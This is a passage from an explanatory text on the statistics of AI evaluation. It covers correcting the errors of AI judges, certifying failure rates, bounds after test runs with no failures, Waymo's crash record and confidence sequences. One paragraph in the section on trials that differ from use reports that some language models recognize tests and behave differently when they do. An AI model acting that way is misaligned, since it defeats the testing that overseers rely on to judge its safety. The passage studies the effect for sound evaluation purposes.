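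This is strong evidence for PPI++ over Rogan-Gladen, but not for using these judges rather than the human votes alone. Each calibration set contained about 41 to 49 human votes, which by themselves would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide by the normal formula. The judges' estimated $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, so even the best correction could gain little precision from their scores.

### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

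Before releasing a system, a company may want to show that its failure rate is below some limit $\alpha$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this that uses a judge and a small human-labelled set. It aims to certify systems that fail at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time. The test first converts the limit into the share of outputs that the judge would flag at that failure rate, $\alpha' = f + (s-f)\alpha$. It certifies the system if the judge flags a smaller share than

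$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}.$$

The terms under the square root come from the same three sources of uncertainty as before. Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a 25% limit, 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels. If the labels include 25 failures and 75 good outputs, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs, then $\alpha'$ is 30%. The system passes if the judge flags less than 25.0% of outputs, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate below 18.8%.

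A test that used only the 100 human labels would require an observed failure rate below about 17.9%, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts help only a little. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, a corrected rate of 24.1% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the error rates the oracle gap, and prove it always exists.

They also derive the condition under which using the judge is better than relying on the human labels alone. A good judge makes it easier to certify an acceptable system when failures are common, but the condition is much harder to meet when they are rare. If the maximum acceptable failure rate is 2% and the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 95% of failures must wrongly flag less than about 0.7% of good outputs to be worth using.

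In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test kept false certifications at about 5%. Tests based on PPI usually certified more of the acceptable systems, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method also estimates the judge's error rates, which can help a tester choose a judge. They warn that testers should use separate human labels to make that choice, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration set makes false certification more likely.

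The abstract describes the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem limits the chance of false certification to the chosen 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. These terms can be large. Suppose a judge catches 70% of failures and never flags good outputs, and the calibration set contains only five failures. The judge has a 17% chance of catching all five, in which case the test treats its true-positive rate as exactly 100%. With a 5% limit on the failure rate and 10,000 verdicts, the system then passes if the judge flags less than 4.6% of outputs. If the system fails 5% of the time, the judge flags only about 3.5% of its outputs, so it almost always passes when the judge has caught all five calibration failures. The chance of false certification is therefore about 17% instead of 5%. Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper-Pearson limits for the judge's error rates in such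 cases.

### Carrying a judge's error rates to another system

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every system. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out the resulting bias in November 2026. If the judge has rates $s_0$ and $f_0$ on the calibration set but $s$ and $f$ on the new system, then even with unlimited data the corrected rate is off by

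$$\frac{\theta(s-s_0) + (1-\theta)(f-f_0)}{s_0-f_0}.$$

A judge with a 2% false-positive rate on the system used for calibration may wrongly flag 3% of a new system's good outputs because the new system writes in a less familiar style. If both systems have a true failure rate of 1.3%, correcting the new system's score with the 2% rate will give about 2.5%, so the new system will appear to fail about twice as often as the first.

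A judge's error rates can differ between agents even when it doesn't know which agent it is marking, because different agents produce different runs and the judge may be less accurate on some kinds of run. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Applying the average error rates to an agent left out of the calibration set gave errors from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

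*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a correction can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler used two judges to mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the results for biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
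|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the judge's error much worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value. Using PPI++ with a shared calibration set does not avoid the problem, because Fiedler proves that the weight needed to remove the bias turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

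Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with an interval for the difference. A large difference is a good reason not to share the calibration set, but a small one does not show that sharing is safe. If a judge is more lenient towards one model and accepts 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, $J$ stays the same, but the formula of Ameur and colleagues gives a bias of 5 points divided by $J$, or 12.5 points when $J$ is 0.4. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the two models were nearly tied. Comparing $s$ and $f$ separately is therefore safer.

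A judge can also agree well with people overall and still rate one system too high and another too low. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, people gave two systems the same average rating of 3.15, while the judge gave them 3.50 and 2.90. The judge's scores for both systems passed the study's test of agreement with humans. With only 20 answers per system, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

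Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments and measured reliability as Hardy and colleagues did, but with judges in place of scaffolds. Because particular judges favour particular systems, a test with one judge has a limit on its reliability that adding questions cannot raise. On MT-Bench, this limit was 0.60 across nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. It rose to 0.99 when the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one separately. But an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so a tester has to present each pair in both orders. Anand's measure compares judges only with one another, so reliability can be high even when all the judges are wrong, for example if they all prefer long answers more than people do.

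Ameur and colleagues' advice depends on whether the calibration set covers the kinds of run that the new agent produces. In one of their simulated examples, 20% of an agent's runs were of kinds that had no usable human labels. Successes on the other runs contributed 44.5 percentage points to its success rate. The runs without usable labels could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the data support only a range from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, while extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is outside the range. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range and ranking one agent above another only if their ranges do not overlap. Having the AI judge score more runs of the kinds without usable labels would not narrow the range, because the judge's accuracy on them would still be unknown.

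When there is money for new human labels, they recommend auditing a random sample of the new agent's own runs. For each run $i$, a statistical model uses the judge's verdict and features such as length to predict the human label, giving $\hat m_i$. The tester audits the run with a known probability $\varphi_i$, and $R_i$ is 1 if it is audited and 0 otherwise. The estimated success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right].$$

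If the tester audits 12% of runs, each prediction error found in the audit is given a weight of about 8.3 (1/0.12) to account for the runs that nobody checked. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the prediction for each run does not use that run's human label. The formula extends prediction-powered inference (PPI) to cases where some runs are more likely to be audited than others.

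In a simulation with four agents, correcting every agent's scores with the same judge error rates produced biases of up to 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the ranking of the agents was wrong in all 250 repetitions. Random audits reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points and raised coverage to about 94% to 95%. Another simulation divided runs into 48 kinds by length, task and number of tool calls. Correcting each kind separately left an average error of 7.7 points, even with 4,800 calibration labels, while auditing 12% of the new runs reduced the average error to about 2 points. Both simulations made the judges less accurate on some runs by design, so they show how large the error can be without establishing its usual size. Ameur and colleagues say that tests with live judges are still needed.

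Using more AI judges is a weaker remedy than using human labels. If a judge scores a difficult run correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over three independent attempts is correct only 35% of the time. Researchers can estimate the error rates of three different judges without human labels if the judges' errors are independent, but different judges often make the same mistakes. When Ameur and colleagues simulated such shared errors, this method's average error rose to 3.4 points, while that of a 10% human audit stayed below 1 point.

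### What classical test theory measures

Some evaluators try to assess AI judges without human labels by using statistics from classical test theory. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of these statistics on 210 constructed science answers. Each answer contained some of the ten facts on a checklist, so the correct verdicts were known exactly. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist items.

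One of the statistics, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test tend to rank people in the same way. For $K$ yes-or-no items it is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{\sigma_X^2}\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that satisfy item $k$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A reader who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given a perfect judge the same mark.

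KR-20 depends on the variance of the total scores, which reflects how much the answers differ in quality. If all the answers contain about the same number of facts, the variance is small and KR-20 is low even when the judge makes no mistakes. In Zhu's simulations, changing the spread of quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same. Scores from one judge with one prompt don't show how the scores would change with a different judge, so the formula cannot separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers.

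The other two statistics concern decisions to pass or fail an answer. The judge's decisions were right for 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the pass mark, but an index of dependability ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. For the error-free verdicts, the index was still only 0.54 to 0.68. A second method, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, gave 75% to 85% for the error-free verdicts because it estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of checklist items, which is useful for assessing the checklist but not the judge.

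Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the human labels too and reporting the judge's two error rates. The judge was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the facts that were missing and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present. Of the 130 checklist items, 5 accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator can see where to rewrite the instructions.

### When human labellers disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. If people wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as failures, a system with a true failure rate of 1.3% has a human-labelled rate of about 2.3%, and PPI will estimate the human-labelled rate rather than the true one. The labelling procedure can also hide the judge's errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, labellers saw the judge's verdict on the form, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

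On some questions, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Whether a joke is offensive depends on whom the tester asks, so the estimand could be the average share of people who would flag an output, or the share of outputs that a majority would flag. Suppose one fifth of a system's outputs would each be flagged by 60% of people, and the rest by 5%. The first estimand is then 16% and the second is 20%.

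With one random labeller per output in the calibration set, the corrected failure rate is 16%. Taking the majority vote of three labellers gives 13.5%, which is no closer to 20%, because three people often miss a majority view held by 60% of people. Eleven labellers give 15.1%. The corrected failure rate therefore depends on the number of labellers, even when the system and the judge stay the same.

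In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They fitted simulations to five sets of human ratings, including judgments of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They simulated two models, one whose answers had the same distribution as the human raters' and one with some noise added. They then checked which combinations of items and raters were enough to show that the first model was better.

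Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the tester divides them well between items and raters. The best division depends on the estimand. More items generally help more than more raters when measuring agreement with the majority vote, while more raters per item are better for measuring the whole range of opinion.

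The budget of 1,000 may be optimistic, because the simulations treated ratings of different items as independent. In practice, one person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real raters together with their ratings. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The worse model in that comparison had 30% of its responses randomly altered, so smaller differences would need more ratings.

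Ratings by one person form a cluster, like questions about one passage, and so do one person's labels used to check an AI judge. If one expert labels all 1,000 outputs in a calibration set, PPI estimates how often that expert would flag the system's work. Labelling more outputs makes this estimate more precise, but measuring how much the rate depends on the choice of expert requires labels from other people.

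## Error rates in deployment and runs with no failures

Even with perfect labels, a tester may find no failures, like the company whose agent passed all 300 trials. A run with no failures puts an upper bound on the plausible failure rate, but that bound is often far above the rate that matters when millions of people use the system.

### The bound after a clean run

If every trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. As in Clopper and Pearson's method, the upper limit is the rate at which such a good result would be improbable. For a one-sided 95% limit,

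$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so $0.05^{1/n}$ is close to $1 - 3/n$ when $n$ is large, and the limit is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 300 trials with no failures, the exact limit is 0.99%, slightly below the 1.02% from Martin's contour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
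|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million |

Three million trials may be affordable for a spam filter, but they would cost $300 million for an agent whose tasks cost $100 each, not including the cost of checking the results.

If the true failure rate equals an upper limit of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is still $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 63%. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 0.99%, which allows nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

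The test is also hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate must be about one in 28 million.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Their main concern was software such as aircraft flight controls, for which the target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take a thousand test rigs running day and night about 340 years.

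They also gave a Bayesian version. Suppose we know nothing about the hourly failure rate $\lambda$ and give it a flat prior. After $t$ hours without a failure, its density is $te^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty te^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac12.$$

A year without failures therefore justifies only even odds of a second year without failures. To justify much better odds, the tester has to believe before the test that the system is very reliable. That belief could come from how engineers built the system or from the record of similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up for a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

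Littlewood and other researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which uses prior evidence without requiring a complete prior. The tester states only a confidence $c$ that the failure rate is at most some very low value $\varepsilon$. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. To support a claim that the rate is at most $b$, where $b$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the least favourable prior puts probability $c$ at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

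$$\frac{c(1-\varepsilon)^n}{c(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-c)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most one in a million, and $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million. A tester who starts with $c$ at 90% needs about 830,000 trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence in the claim. Starting at 80% takes about 1.7 million, and starting at 50% takes about 3.3 million, which is more than the ordinary bound requires.

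The benefit disappears if the prior evidence concerns only the target. A tester who is 90% sure that the rate is at most one in a million, and has no other prior evidence, is still only 90% sure after any number of trials without a failure. This is because the least favourable prior places the two possibilities on either side of the target, so close together that no test can distinguish them.

Conservative use of prior evidence can thus reduce the testing by a factor of a few, but a billion-hour target would require a reduction by a factor of thousands. Operators usually respond by starting with a small deployment and expanding it as their record without failures grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a paper on driverless cars, cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, along with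 a conservative method for limiting the risk during the expansion. With the flat prior, a fleet that expands its total mileage by 10% has a 91% chance of adding those miles without a failure. The chance of doubling the total without a failure is 50% regardless of the number of steps, but smaller steps let the operator reconsider after fewer miles.

### Imprecise probabilities for language models

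*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it succeeds on all of the next $m$ tasks. Reliability therefore depends on the operational profile, the distribution of tasks that users bring. If a model fails on 0.1% of coding tasks and 2% of legal tasks, the chance of 100 tasks without a failure is 75% for a user whose tasks are 90% coding and 10% legal, and 35% for a user who divides tasks equally between the two.

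Their method, called HIP-LLM, groups tasks into subdomains, such as Python and C++, within broader domains, such as coding and law. In domain $i$, the success rate $\theta_{ij}$ of subdomain $j$ has the prior

$$\theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\mu_i\nu_i,\,(1-\mu_i)\nu_i\bigr),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the domain's average success rate and $\nu_i$ sets how similar its subdomains are. Results in Python therefore affect the estimate for C++, through the same kind of partial pooling as in HiBayES. The operational profile supplies the weights for combining subdomains into domains and domains into an overall success rate.

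HIP-LLM differs from HiBayES mainly in its priors for $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$. The analyst gives each prior parameter a range instead of a single value, computes a posterior for every combination of values, and reports the highest and lowest results as an envelope.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with 3 heads in 10 coin tosses and a Beta prior whose two parameters can each be anywhere from 1 to 3. They give a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the posterior mean, but it should be 0.29 to 0.43, because the extremes occur when one parameter is 1 and the other is 3.

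The choice of prior matters much more after a clean run. With a single domain and a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior on the success rate, the chance that the next $m$ tasks succeed after $n$ clean trials is

$$\frac{B(\alpha+n+m,\;\beta)}{B(\alpha+n,\;\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. With a uniform prior this equals $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, which is again about one half when $m$ equals $n$. Now let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, with higher values expecting more failures. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the next 1,000 tasks all succeed is anywhere from 5% to 48%. After 30,000 clean trials, it is between 94% and 98%. A single prior would have given one figure in each case and concealed how little the 300 trials had settled.

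The main results are six theorems that give the envelopes for success rates and future failure-free runs at the level of subdomains, domains and the whole model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to several benchmark datasets and conclude that it describes reliability with more nuance than existing approaches. But benchmark tasks cannot show whether the predicted failure-free runs would occur among real users.

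HIP-LLM assumes that domains are independent, on the grounds that coding and law require different skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, fits many benchmarks with one underlying capability. If errors in the domain estimates are positively correlated, the overall envelope will be too narrow. HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent, as when each one starts in a new chat, so it excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

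### When the trials differ from use

The rule of three limits the failure rate on tasks drawn in the same way as the trials. Let $q_j$ be the share of trials that are of kind $j$, $w_j$ the share of real use, and $r_j$ the failure rate. If no kind is more than $K$ times as common in use as in the trials, then

$$\sum_j w_j r_j \;\le\; K\sum_j q_j r_j.$$

The limit for real use is therefore $K$ times the limit for the trials. If difficult complaints make up 1% of the company's 300 trials but 10% of its customers' requests, $K$ is at least 10, so 300 trials without a failure show at best that the failure rate in use is below about 10%. If the trials omit a kind of request that customers make, $K$ is infinite. If that kind makes up 5% of requests, all of those requests could fail in use and the trials would still show no failures.

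If the 300 runs were ten near-identical variations on each of 30 tasks, they may provide only as much information as 30 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.99% to 9.5%. A checker that misses one failure in five would raise the 0.99% limit to 1.2%.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that the usual guarantee also requires that developers not use the test cases to choose the system. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 tasks will eventually get a run with no failures. That run shows that the fixes worked on those tasks, but the bound no longer applies, because the developer chose the final version for its success on them.

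Even a good match between tests and use may not last. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated. Deployment itself can also change the tasks. If an agent handles refunds well, customers may bring it more complicated disputes, and people who want refunds they are not owed may learn which stories it accepts. A random sample of last year's requests would not reflect either change.

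Updates raise a similar problem, because trials measure only the version tested. If the 300 clean trials cover ten versions with 30 trials each, the current version's 30 trials again give a limit of 9.5%. The earlier trials count only to the extent that the updates have not made the system worse. It may be reasonable to believe this about a small change, but the earlier trials cannot show whether it is true.

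Researchers have also found that recent language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and that some then behave differently. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and never fails on those, while in real use it behaves as it does on the other 10%. Only about 30 of the 300 clean trials are then informative about real use. If it recognizes every trial, the trials provide no evidence about its failure rate when it believes the task is real, and more trials of the same kind would not help. The tester then needs trials that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

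### Waymo's driving record

Driverless cars have one of the largest public records of real use of any AI system. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human-driver benchmark of 3.77. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

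Waymo draws 95% intervals on its charts. It calculates the intervals for crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events at a constant rate per mile. It uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for the reductions. Given the total number of crashes in the two groups, Waymo's share of them follows a binomial distribution that depends on the ratio of the two crash rates but not on their overall level, so an interval for the share converts into an interval for the ratio.

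The human benchmark comes from so many miles that its sampling error hardly matters, so we can treat it as exact and calculate approximate intervals from the published reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
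| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals cover only the randomness in Waymo's crash counts, not the uncertainty from choices made in setting the human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, on surface streets only, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction would be 74%, which is outside the interval in the table. Waymo gives no interval for the correction and acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction, and its reduction is still 82%.

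The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful, sober driver needs a different estimand. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. Waymo says it cannot calculate a benchmark for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all vehicles, and 90% fewer in a stricter comparison with recent car models.

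Waymo also pools all its software releases, so the 82% is an average over several years of versions. Recent versions count most because most of the miles are recent, but the figure cannot show whether the latest release is better or worse than the one before. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so the figure does not apply to them.

### What independent researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact during that period, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars met or might have met this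 standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 75% if only random variation in the count of 64 is considered. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

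The results differed more between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses used different outcomes, years and human benchmarks, which may each explain part of the gap between their San Francisco results. Teoh and colleagues used crash rates for whole urban areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where it drives.

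Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, uses the same federal reports to study how often crashes injure someone. A driverless car between customers has nobody in it to hurt, and 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so Jang attributes about 42% of the gap to empty cars.

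Jang compares the severity of crashes, not how often they happen, so this does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage comes from empty cars. As a rough check, if injuries in Waymo's crashes became more common by the same ratio, 44 to 28, the reduction in injury crashes per mile would fall from 82% to about 72%. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

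All these studies depend on reports that the companies write themselves. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the descriptions, and compared its answers with separate data fields on the same forms. The contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the model following the operator's framing of events. Many descriptions also left out facts that the forms recorded elsewhere, including 18% of airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, which avoids that error, but their other judgments relied on the companies' descriptions.

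The federal reporting rules also changed on June 16, 2025, bringing the thresholds closer to those for human drivers (Waymo 2025, release notes). A drop in reported minor crashes after that date could come from the new rules. Injury and airbag crashes must still be reported, so the change affects the main comparisons less.

Real use also brings failures that a test of the software would miss. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged Waymo most clearly at fault in one in Austin, where a car's front wheel came off.

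### Deaths

The record provides much less evidence about deaths than about injuries, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles in that period, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The US road death rate is somewhat more than one per 100 million miles, so this record could not show whether the death rate for Waymo's cars was lower than that or several times higher.

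In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer was 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the 275 million figure applies only if there are no deaths over that distance.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its figures for serious injury or death imply about three crashes, any of which may have been fatal. For any number of fatal crashes from zero to three, the 95% interval for the rate would include 1.09 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were a fifth of that, it would need about 800 million miles to have a 90% chance of showing that its rate was lower.

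The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, though the ratio of deaths to injuries may differ between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The conservative method could combine this kind of prior evidence with road miles, if someone can say how much confidence to place in the simulations.

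### Checking a running total

Waymo updates its figures regularly, and a company that monitors an AI agent may check its failure rate every day. An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage for one check at a time fixed in advance. With repeated checks of a growing total, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate keeps rising. For approximately normal data with equally spaced checks, it rises as follows:

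| Number of checks | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

If someone checks an interval enough times as data come in, it is certain to exclude the true value at some point. They can therefore get an interval that excludes an unwelcome value, even if that value is true, by stopping data collection as soon as this happens.

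A run with no failures can also mislead if testing continues until one occurs. Suppose a company restarts its count after every failure and releases its agent after 300 successes in a row. An agent that fails 2% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of reaching 300 from any given restart, but if testing continues it will eventually pass, after about 21,000 trials on average. The final 300 trials seem to show a failure rate below 1%, even though the true rate is 2%.

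A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each check of the data, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value, however many checks there are. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. One way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow, and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were $p$. If $p$ is the true rate, no betting strategy can change the gambler's expected wealth, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval at each check consists of every $p$ for which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

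One strategy spreads the bets evenly over all possible failure rates. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,du}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

The coverage holds even if the even spread, which looks like a uniform prior, is a poor choice, though a poor choice makes the intervals wider. After 200 failures in 10,000 trials, the ordinary interval is 1.7% to 2.3%, and the confidence sequence gives 1.5% to 2.6%. The second interval is about twice as wide because it has to remain valid whenever the results are checked.

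When a run has no failures, a better strategy is to bet everything on no failures. The gambler's wealth is then $(1-p)^{-n}$ until the first failure, and it reaches $20 when $p$ reaches $1-0.05^{1/n}$. The tester can therefore safely check the ordinary no-failures bound after every trial, provided they never restart the count. But the first failure leaves the gambler with nothing, so the bound cannot fall further. A gambler who stakes half the money on no failures and spreads the other half evenly can continue after a failure. With that strategy, 300 trials without a failure give a bound of 1.2% instead of 1.0%.

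Allowing for repeated checks makes little difference to Waymo's main result. If we treat the human benchmark as exact and spread the bets evenly over crash rates from zero to the human rate, the confidence sequence for the reduction in injury crashes runs from 77% to 86%, compared with 79% to 85% for a single check. Leaving out the correction for unreported human crashes changes the estimate by more than this widening.

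These sequences assume a constant failure rate, so a software update that changes the rate also voids their guarantee. A developer can start a new sequence with each release, as long as the decision to start again does not depend on the failures so far. Each new sequence then has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate at some point. Over 20 independent releases, the chance that at least one sequence misses could be as high as 64%.
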